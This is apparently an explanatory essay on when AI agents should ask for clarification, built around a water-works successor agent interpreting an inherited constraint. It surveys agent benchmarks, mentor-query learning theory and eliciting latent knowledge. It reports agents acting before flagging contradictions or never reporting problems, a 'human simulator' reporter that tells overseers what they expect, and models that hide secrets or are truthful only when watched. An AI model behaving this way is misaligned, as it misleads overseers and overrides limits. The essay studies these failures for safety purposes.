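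The 17 models averaged 45.7 per cent, and none reached 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. The models averaged 80.6 per cent for acting correctly when they should have acted, and 59.1 per cent for holding back correctly when they shouldn't have. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. The models averaged about 39 per cent on ambiguous instructions, which were harder than most of the other problems and are the closest match to the successor's choice between T1, T2 and T3.

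Being good at the work didn't make a model better at knowing when to stop. A model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second. The models were also no more careful when an action would change something, correctly holding back on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8 per cent of tasks that only needed a report. This is a problem for the water works, where the successor should be most cautious just before it opens a valve.

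In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74 per cent of failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning but carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of all the runs where an agent should have held back, it gave a response that counted as a refusal after it had already acted or delivered what it should have withheld. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs that involved a change.

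In another 17.8 per cent of those runs, the agent took no harmful action but never said there was a problem. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems right. A successor that stopped this way would keep the doubtful water out of the river, but it wouldn't ask anyone what to do, and the tank would slowly fill.

AgentAbstain counts both refusing and asking as holding back, so a good score doesn't show that an agent will ask. It is a better test of whether an agent holds back, which is the safe default, than of whether the agent also asks, as it should.

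### How late is too late?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a long task. In 84 tasks with missing information, they prevented the agent from asking and supplied the information themselves at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the number of steps the agent needed with full instructions. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models on three sets of tasks.

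The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Where to find the data (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A rule or threshold (software tasks) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

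An agent that learns its goal late has already wasted most of its work. Learning a rule late did less harm, and the agent still did better than if it had never learned the rule. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the paper's figures for software tasks contradict this. The evidence about rules is limited. In the tool-use tasks, knowing the rule from the start made no difference, and in a third set of tasks, which simulates office work, no agent succeeded on any task with a missing rule.

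The result for rules also depends on what counts as success. A programming agent that learns a rule near the end can rewrite its code, and the final version passes. But a successor that learns a constraint after releasing water from the works can't undo the release. Gulati and colleagues' gentle decline from 0.81 to 0.68 is therefore probably too optimistic for constraints on irreversible actions. They recommend giving agents their constraints before work starts.

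They then let three models ask freely in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through. Both are too late if the goal is unclear. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That seems harsh, because every task had something missing, although an agent could still succeed at some of them. Asking didn't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude in 11 per cent. All three models are now old, and the sessions covered only seven basic tasks.

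### Vague words and similar things

The successor at the water works has difficulty because "contaminated" could refer to several things in its world, not because the word is vague. The parent applied it without hesitation for years. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested language models on both problems and found them much worse at noticing when a word had several possible referents than when it was vague.

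Poelitz and colleagues tested three models on a puzzle game in which a person sees the target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but only the AI sees the 24 pieces. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI ought to ask which one. The researchers replayed recorded turns of the game to each model, showing the pieces either as an image or as a written description, and counted how often it asked for clarification.

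| Model | Asked when it saw an image | Asked when it read a description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.5 asked less often than the older GPT-5, so newer models don't always ask more. GPT-5's questions about images were fairly well targeted. It asked on 22.3 per cent of the turns that the original AI player had got wrong and 11.1 per cent of those the player had got right. With written descriptions, the difference nearly disappeared.

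The models had more doubt than they expressed. When the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the right one, it gave the piece it had placed an average probability of 55 per cent, and that piece was correct 53 per cent of the time. By its own estimates, GPT-4.1 was wrong nearly half the time, so it should have asked much more often. But it was poor at identifying which of its placements were wrong, so telling it to ask when in doubt wouldn't have been enough.

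Poelitz and colleagues then made the game harder in two ways. When they made the person's instructions vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty and more often declined to place a piece. When they kept the instructions the same but added similar pieces, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the models' reported uncertainty hardly changed. The models often switched to one of the wrong pieces and stayed nearly as confident as before, rather than spreading their confidence across the similar pieces. A successor that behaved like this would ask about a badly written constraint but fail to ask about a clear one that no longer fitted its circumstances.

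A human overseer might not notice the mistake either. In a study with 210 people, those who read the AI's usual messages without seeing its board accepted 78 per cent of its wrong placements. The share fell to 36 per cent when the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on about half of the wrong turns. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the answers to choose those turns. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, people didn't make better decisions.

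### How often agents ask in ordinary use

Anthropic has measured how often Claude Code asks for clarification. The Decoder reports that on complex tasks, Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent. An Anthropic caption reposted by MarketNews gives the sample as 500,000 interactive sessions.

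Claude asks more as the work gets harder, which is encouraging. But these figures count only the questions it asked, not the turns where it should have asked and didn't. HiL-Bench suggests there could be many of those.

### A missing detail or a missing concept

In all of these tests, the agent interacts with a person or a program simulating one. None involves an agent asking questions of the agent that gave it the work, as a successor would with its parent. Trinh and colleagues mention two earlier systems, AgentCoder and ChatDev, in which agents ask each other questions, but those agents are peers working on the same job.

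HiL-Bench's questions are also easier to answer than the successor's would be. The benchmark accepts a gap only if it has a single definite answer, and the stand-in for the human has that answer on its list. A parent asked about breakdown products may never have formed a view. The benchmark also requires the gaps to be independent, so that one answer never reveals another. At the water works the answers are closely connected, so the successor can settle forty releases with two questions. An agent could do well on HiL-Bench without being able to generalise from one answer to other cases.

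The biggest difference is that these tasks withhold or blur information without changing the agent's world model. The database tasks come closest to changing it. In one, the person wants only "overcrowded" schools, but the database has no field for overcrowding, so the agent has to relate a human concept to a structure with no counterpart for it. Even there, the agent can interpret the English word "overcrowded" and detect that the field is missing. After a real ontology shift, an agent may have nothing to indicate the gap, like the CoinRun agent that had never needed to learn what a coin was.

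That situation would be hard to create for a language model, which has read about nearly everything, including bacteria in rivers. For a successor built on a language model, a missing concept may therefore be less dangerous than the failure these tests found, where the agent has everything it needs to notice the problem but carries on without asking.

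## How many questions does a guarantee of safety take?

Most of the language-model agents in those tests asked too few questions, but it isn't obvious how many would be enough. Two questions settle the meaning of "contaminated" at the water works only because the successor has three candidate translations and assumes that one of them is right. Learning theorists have studied agents that can't make such a short list. They work out how often an agent must ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows the right action when asked, to guarantee that it will be safe. Depending on the assumptions, the answer ranges from a small fraction of the agent's decisions to nearly all of them.

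The agent needs a mentor because it can't learn to avoid irreversible harm by trial and error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. An agent can choose action *a* or *b*. In one possible world, *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the bad state, which Kosoy calls a trap. Most earlier guarantees assume there are no traps, or that the agent can start afresh after falling into one. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they come across.

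### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input x describing its situation, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps safely. A thousand actions that are each 99.9 per cent safe leave only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

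The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus the agent's own chance. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret to approach zero as T grows, which is stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, where only the average regret per step must approach zero. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

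Low regret shows only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. The paper suggests that it may be better not to use AI at all in a high-stakes application where no mentor is almost always safe.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to cases it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the action the mentor would take in case x, then for any two cases x and x′,

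|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the safety the agent gives up in case x by copying what the mentor did in case x′. The right side is a constant, L, times the distance between the two cases. So copying the mentor's action from a very similar case is nearly as safe as asking about the new one, but it gets less reliable as the cases get further apart.

### When occasional questions aren't enough

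Their first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would.

The proof uses inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1, and only two actions. It divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

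Suppose that T is 1,000,000, L is 1, the agent may ask 10,000 questions, and the line has 20,000 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least half the sections, so it has to guess there. About half of those guesses are wrong, which makes roughly 250,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The agent's chance of getting through safely is only about 4 per cent. More sections would help, because they would be narrower and each wrong guess would be less dangerous. With a million sections, the agent would have at least a 61 per cent chance even if it guessed wrong every time.

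In this extreme case, the safe action switches back and forth across thousands of sections with no pattern for the agent to learn. A constraint that people can state in a sentence is usually much more regular.

### Following a learned policy

Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. A class can qualify by having a finite VC dimension, as long as the inputs don't cluster too heavily in one region. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, rules of the form "hold the water if the concentration is above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would lead to holding water with a low concentration and releasing water with a higher one. If an adversary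 may choose the inputs, the class has to meet a stricter condition called finite Littlestone dimension.

Their algorithm works like this:

1. Give a starting weight to each policy in the class, or to a finite set of policies that approximates the class.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
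4. Find the nearest recorded case in which the mentor took that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and record the answer.
5. If it is close enough, take the action.

The random questions in step 2 keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check in step 4 limits the harm each one can do. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent that takes a million steps with one input dimension will take about 100 wrong actions. Each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 1 per cent.

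For n input dimensions, they prove that

- regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T
- the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Dividing the number of questions by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks, T^(−1/(4n+2)). With a million steps, the agent asks on 10 per cent of them in one dimension (1,000,000^(−1/6)) and about 72 per cent in ten dimensions (1,000,000^(−1/42)). The table leaves out the constants, which could make the real figures higher or lower.

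| Input dimensions | Share asked in 1,000 steps | Share asked in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 40 | 96% | 92% |

A successor that described water by the concentrations of the 40 listed substances would be on the bottom row. It would ask about nearly all of its 1,000 releases and save its parent hardly any work.

The number of questions rises so steeply because the agent needs an answered case near every case it might meet. In this calculation, "near" means within 0.0001 when there is one dimension, and 10,000 answers are enough to cover the line from 0 to 1. With ten dimensions, "near" means within about 0.27, but the agent still needs roughly half a million answers.

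The safety guarantee also weakens. With a million steps and ten dimensions, the regret formula gives 0.52 × 13.8, or about 7, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. If we ignore constants, T would have to reach about 10^42 before the formula fell below 1 and the agent asked on only a tenth of its steps. But these are upper bounds for one algorithm, and a better one may need fewer questions.

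### Bayesian agents

The other main approach doesn't need a distance between cases. It uses a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each of many possible models and updates these probabilities as it learns. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. Such an agent is reluctant to try anything new, so it also has a mentor to ask. It asks when a world model and a mentor model, both drawn at random from its beliefs, suggest that the mentor would do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

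Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any event that has never happened. For any such event, they consider a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model until the event happens. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the model, and so it avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

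This could be very useful after an ontology shift, because nobody has to define which events are bad. If the parent has never released water with breakdown products, a pessimistic successor would avoid being the first to do so, even without a translation of "contaminated". But the theorem covers only events that the successor's observations and actions can distinguish, so it wouldn't protect swimmers from bacteria that no sensor detects.

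The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If β is the share of its belief that it covers, its chance of breaking a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the starting weight of the true world model, and c is the weight of the zero-reward model relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, then keeping the chance below 1 per cent requires β to be within 10^(−11) of 1. Letting the mentor act for a while first could raise w considerably and make this less demanding.

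These results don't establish how many questions the agent will ask. If its probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, that probability would go to zero, but the agent would still be expected to ask about 2,000 questions in a million steps. A slower decline would mean many more. Cohen and Hutter have only these long-run results, and in general no computer could run their agent in a reasonable time.

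Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do give a bound. Their agent tries only to act as its mentor would. It keeps several likely models of the mentor, takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action, and uses what is left over as the probability of asking. For example, if one model predicts "release" with probability 0.9 and "hold" with 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the agent releases with probability 0.6, holds with 0.1 and asks with 0.3. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, they prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

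|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

|A| is the number of actions, w is the starting weight of the true model of the mentor, and α sets how unlikely a model must be before the agent ignores it. The agent may ask infinitely often, but its questions have to become rarer. If it always asked with a probability of at least 0.1, the sum would grow without limit.

They also show that an event that would have been very unlikely with the mentor in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge, provided that the true model stays among those the agent takes seriously. A small α makes the true model more likely to stay among them, but the bound on the number of questions grows as the cube of 1/α.

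In practice the agent may ask far less than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agency, where it recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if its choices clearly differed from what they wanted. With about half a million possible models of the mentor, it asked on average 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4 per cent of its recommendations. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to rule anything out. The test was easy, though, because the true model was on the agent's list.

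Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and about its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor only has to never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans the best action under it. It takes that action only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking it. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. Over time the agent can do better than its advisor, because it learns which of the advisor's possible actions are best.

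For an agent that looks about H steps ahead, the advisor has to act on the order of H^(1/4) times, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses N as N^(3/2). When H is a million, H^(1/4) is about 32. With three hypotheses, the advisor then has to act about 160 times. With 1,000, it has to act about a million times, as many as the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

### Doing useful work without a reset

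The 2024 guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can do without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an agent that must also earn rewards in an environment that never resets. The agent's regret is the difference between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent bursts a pipe on its first day, its regret includes the reward lost on every later day when the mentor would have had a working plant.

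They split this regret into two parts: the regret from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have, and the regret from choosing worse actions than the mentor in the situations the agent does reach. They show that an algorithm with regret of at most R in the catastrophe problem has regret of at most (T + 1) · R in the new problem. Since R approaches zero as T grows, the average regret per step in the new problem does too.

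Over T steps in n dimensions, the number of questions and the total regret are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with an extra factor of log T for regret. With a million steps, the agent asks on about 3 per cent of them for one dimension and 53 per cent for ten, compared with 10 and 72 per cent before. But the bound on catastrophe is looser, at 0.44 instead of 0.14 for one dimension, so part of the reduction in questions comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

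Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind to cover infinitely many possible situations. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. With many dimensions, the number of questions grows barely more slowly than the number of steps. They expect starting the agent with a set of past decisions could reduce the number of questions a good deal. The parent's log would help in this way with ordinary water, but it contains no answers about the 40 disputed releases.

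### The assumptions after an ontology shift

All these guarantees depend on the mentor, and the two Plaut papers assume a mentor with a fixed policy that gives an action in every case. The parent at the water works may well satisfy this. If the successor asks about water with breakdown products, the parent checks for the 40 listed substances, finds none and tells it to release the water. The successor copies the parent and has no regret, because regret measures only how much worse it does than its parent. If T2 is right, all ten of these releases are forbidden and the theorem still holds. (Whether the parent could give a better answer about a concept it lacks is a separate problem.)

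The assumption that the parent's policy is fixed may fail with a more thoughtful parent. Once the successor has explained breakdown products, the parent might forbid water that it would have allowed a week earlier, but the successor would still rely on the parent's earlier answers.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes part of this. Its experts may not always be available, and the learner incurs a penalty for their answers and learns how to correct those answers. But it still assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover a parent whose understanding changes with the conversation.

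Kosoy's assumption about the advisor is easier to violate. If T2 is right and the damage to the river is permanent, a parent that releases water containing breakdown products falls into a trap. Her algorithm then treats the release as safe because the parent might make it.

The guarantees also assume that the truth is in the agent's class of policies or models. For the Plaut algorithms, designers have to specify this class in advance, in terms of the inputs the successor receives. If the class contains only T1, T2 and T3, and "contaminated" really meant water that can make people ill, the assumption is false. The successor might still discover the mistake through its random questions, but the guarantee no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues state their version of the assumption as "the imitator can conceive of the demonstrator", and admit it is often unrealistic.

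A Bayesian agent can avoid much of this problem by considering every computer program that could describe its mentor. These include any rule a program can compute from the successor's records, whatever concepts the parent used. But such an agent usually halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and a rule that was short in the parent's concepts may be long in the successor's. If the designers adjust α to match, the bound of Cohen and colleagues grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit multiplies it by 16, and twenty extra bits multiply it by about 10^24. The successor can still represent the parent's rule after the shift, but the guarantee may allow far more questions than anyone could answer.

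The last assumption, that similar cases have similar answers, depends on how the agent measures similarity. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray are probably about equally likely to be cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would make two very different cases look alike. The agent must be able to measure distances in an encoding that works, though Plaut and colleagues don't require it to know the encoding itself. In effect, it needs a perfect novelty detector, and the practical detectors tested so far fall far short of that.

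An ontology shift probably does the most damage here. As with the closeness rule, a successor that compares water only by the 40 listed substances makes every disputed release without asking, except any that a random question happens to cover. A parent that doesn't know the answer can say so, and the successor can detect a missing candidate when the parent's answers contradict every candidate on the list. An encoding that leaves out the important difference gives no such sign, because the successor usually never asks the question that would reveal the problem.

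The designers can't fix this by measuring everything, because each new measurement adds a dimension and so increases the number of questions the guarantee takes. They would have to find a small set of measurements that captures every difference the parent would care about, and finding that set requires much of the translation they were trying to avoid.

If the parent is gone, the successor's only option in an unfamiliar case is to hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act, and proves that this works when enough of its inputs are close to what it already knows. When every input is far from what it knows, the agent has no safe way to explore. At the water works, the successor could still protect the river by holding all the unfamiliar water, but it would never learn which water the parent would have released.

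## Can the parent or a human answer a question about concepts they lack?

The guarantees from learning theory assume that any answer the mentor gives is useful. At the water works, the parent checks only for the 40 listed substances, so it will readily approve a release that contains breakdown products, answering as if it had been asked about clean water.

The successor translates the constraint from the parent's concepts into its own. To ask what the constraint means, it then has to translate its question into the concepts of the parent or human, and this can lose the distinction it is asking about.

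### How a question loses its point

A definition in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the loss easy to see. Let λ̂(x) be the description of a situation x in one ontology, and λ(x) its description in another. A linear translation from the first ontology to the second is a linear function Ψ such that, for every x,

Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x)

If two situations have the same description in the first ontology but different descriptions in the second, no such Ψ exists, because a function can't map one input to two outputs.

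The parent describes water by 40 concentrations, so it describes both clean water and water with breakdown products as 40 zeros. The successor can work out this description perfectly from what it knows about the molecules, but nobody can tell from the description whether the water contains breakdown products. De Blanc's method has the same limitation, since it assigns the same value to two new states that translate into the same old state, however much the difference between them matters.

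Asking a badly translated question can be worse than not asking. The parent will say yes to forty zeros whichever of T1, T2 and T3 is right, so the successor should leave their weights at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If it mistakes the yes for a ruling on breakdown products and dead fish, it will discard T2 and T3 and make all 40 disputed releases. By the original weights, that is worth 6.4, while acting on those weights without asking is worth 17.4.

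Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't show that the parent can answer the successor's question. The theorem tolerates small errors in its two conditions, which makes it more useful in practice. But it assumes that both agents already make the same predictions about what they observe, and the successor expects fish to die in water that looks ordinary to the parent.

### Dead fish, samples and new words

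The respondent may know a concept but not the word for it. Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, advise an agent that meets an unfamiliar term to check first whether it lacks the concept or just the name. The parent at the water works lacks the concept of a breakdown product. A human overseer who has never heard the term probably knows that some chemicals turn into others, so a short explanation may be enough.

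The successor could ask about something more familiar, such as "May I release water that kills fish?" This helps to distinguish T1 from T3, but it doesn't separate the ten disputed releases that contain breakdown products from the thirty that don't, because all 40 kill fish. If T2 is right, the correct answer is "It depends why they die", which a respondent who doesn't know about breakdown products is unlikely to say. A plain yes would lead to ten forbidden releases into the river, and a plain no would prevent thirty that the constraint allows.

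Sample cases can preserve the distinction if the successor chooses them well. For example, it could show a human two tanks of dying fish, one with breakdown products in the water and one with too little oxygen. If pumping in air saves only the fish in the second tank, the human can see that the tanks have different problems without learning any chemistry. Two bottles of clear water wouldn't help, because they look the same to a human and give the parent the same forty zeros.

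Another option is to teach the respondent a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines need new words for concepts that only one side has, but warns that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. It mentions a 2023 project that tried to teach people the strategies of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. The project chose chess champions because they were more likely to understand the strategies. By the same reasoning, a toxicologist would be a better respondent here than the plant manager.

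If the parent is a language model, its designers can add a word to its vocabulary directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used examples of a concept to train only the numbers that represent a new word. This worked for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The models could also describe a new word's learned meaning in English. The researchers checked a description by putting it in a model's prompt and measuring whether the description produced the intended behaviour.

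Some descriptions passed this test but made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" made its replies much shorter. So a successor and a language-model parent could agree on a word and use it consistently while the human overseer didn't know what it meant. A new word also probably can't give the parent a concept that the rest of its network can't represent.

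### Would the successor report what it knows?

These ways of asking all depend on the successor telling the respondent what it knows about the tank. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to do this. Their example is a vault containing a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video also looks good if the actions let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI must in some sense know about the picture, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show, but people can't tell from the video that the picture is there.

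Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human concepts, and so reports what a person should believe.
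- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

They give identical answers on the training cases. If people mislabel some of those cases, the simulator even does better, because it copies their mistakes.

A successor trained on an inspector's judgements could go wrong in the same way. If someone asks whether anything in tank 12 would harm fish, a direct translator mentions the breakdown products. A human simulator says the tank is fine, because an inspector with a list of 40 substances would think so.

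Christiano and colleagues tried to eliminate the simulator by improving the training data. For example, the person who plans a break-in can label the video, since he knows what he did. But a reporter trained on this data could reason as well as possible within human concepts and still miss a trick that uses undiscovered physics. AI systems could help people learn the physics, but training a predictor may find such tricks more efficiently than any science that people can follow. People could instead adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, but that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", which would be another ontology shift.

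*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising the simulator for complexity, since it has to contain a model of a whole person. But the direct translator could be even more complex if it has to get from quantum fields to atoms, molecules and finally diamonds. Penalising computing time seems more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but the report describes cases where that fails too. The report seeks a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject an idea. Its counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

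Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that already make sense to the person and have an unambiguous answer, so even a full solution to their problem would leave part of the successor's problem unsolved. They don't expect the model to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases, so a question like "Does 'contaminated' cover breakdown products?" may well fall outside their problem.

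Their treatment of borderline cases does suggest a better way to phrase the query. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, it's unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant. So they would keep asking why something is the way it is until the answer is in familiar terms. The successor could write, "On Monday this tank contained substance 12. Today it contains none, although nobody removed it. May I release the water?" The parent knows all of these concepts, and the description no longer fits clean water. The thirty other disputed releases may have no such history.

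### Eliciting latent knowledge since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, received 197 proposals in a competition early that year and awarded $274,000, but the problem is still open.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the original problem as convincing philosophy but hard to turn into experiments. It reports that the center now works on a "matching sampling principle", roughly the idea that researchers should be able to predict a network's behaviour from how it works about as well as they could by running it many times. The center's own *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central to this work.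 In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director argues that if researchers understood why a model is accurate in training, they could predict when it would stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The director gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

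Experiments on existing models have had partial success. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets and found techniques that helped auditors uncover them. Anthropic trained models to be honest on unrelated data, which raised their average honesty in its tests from 27 to 52 per cent, and careful prompting raised it to 65 per cent. Anthropic made little clear progress on detecting lies. In both cases people already had words for what the model was hiding, so the tests were easier than a case where people lack the concept.

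*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of getting true answers from a model when people can label only easy cases, or none. No method was reliable on all three of the paper's challenges, and each challenge has a counterpart at the water works.

The first challenge was a distracting feature. When the researchers asked for the true statements in a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead. A successor's reporter could similarly learn "looks like the log" instead of "harmless". In the second, the training data contained few or no examples of the thing to detect. The methods had trouble distinguishing safe from malicious computer commands even when half the examples were malicious, and they often did worse when only 1 per cent or none were. The parent's log likewise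 contains no examples of the disputed kinds of water.

The third challenge mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions on questions that have no factual answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture was unrealistic, and that some methods just learned to tell mathematics from politics. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a confident answer as proof that the question has a factual answer.

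*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, so that people can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This is a sensible way to discourage a human simulator. But it is much less clear whether the model's idea of an ideal evaluator would include concepts that no real evaluator has.

### The parent or a human?

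Even if the successor describes the tank truthfully, someone still has to decide how the constraint applies to it. The parent can explain how the constraint worked in practice better than a human can. It can report what it measured before each release, which cases it found difficult, and whether anyone ever corrected it.

But the parent may have misunderstood the operators who gave it the constraint. They may have meant the 40 substances as examples, while the parent took them as the complete list. It would then have followed the wrong constraint without error for years, and it would recommend T1 with full confidence. Asking it repeatedly can average out random mistakes but can't correct this misreading.

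A human overseer can explain what the constraint was for. With the right authority, she can also decide a case that the original constraint left open, which the parent can't do unless the operators gave it that power. But she may share fewer concepts with the successor than the parent does. If the parent and the successor are language models from the same family, they might share nearly all their concepts, while a human might need a lot of chemistry explained to her first. At the water works, the human probably shares more of the successor's concepts, since she knows about fish and swimmers and the parent has only a list.

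It therefore makes sense for the successor to ask the parent "What did you check?" and the human "Why did you want these substances kept out of the river?" If the human replies that the substances make people ill, she has given the successor T4, the meaning missing from its list. Yes-or-no questions about T1, T2 and T3 would have been less likely to reveal it.

If the successor asks both its parent and a human the same question, neither should see the other's answer before responding. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If the human just reads the parent's answer and agrees with it, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

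### Three possible outcomes

A "yes" can mean different things, depending on whether the constraint already settles the case and whether the respondent can see that it does.

| Outcome | At the water works | What the successor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning settles the case, and the respondent can see how | The operators meant the list to include whatever the substances turn into, and the overseer remembers this | Record the ruling and discard the candidates it refutes |
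| The meaning settles the case, but the respondent can't see how | The operators meant the same thing, but the parent checks only the list | Keep the weights as they are, then reword the query or ask someone else |
| The meaning doesn't settle the case | Nothing the operators believed or wanted decides whether breakdown products count | Ask someone with authority to decide, and record the answer as a new rule |

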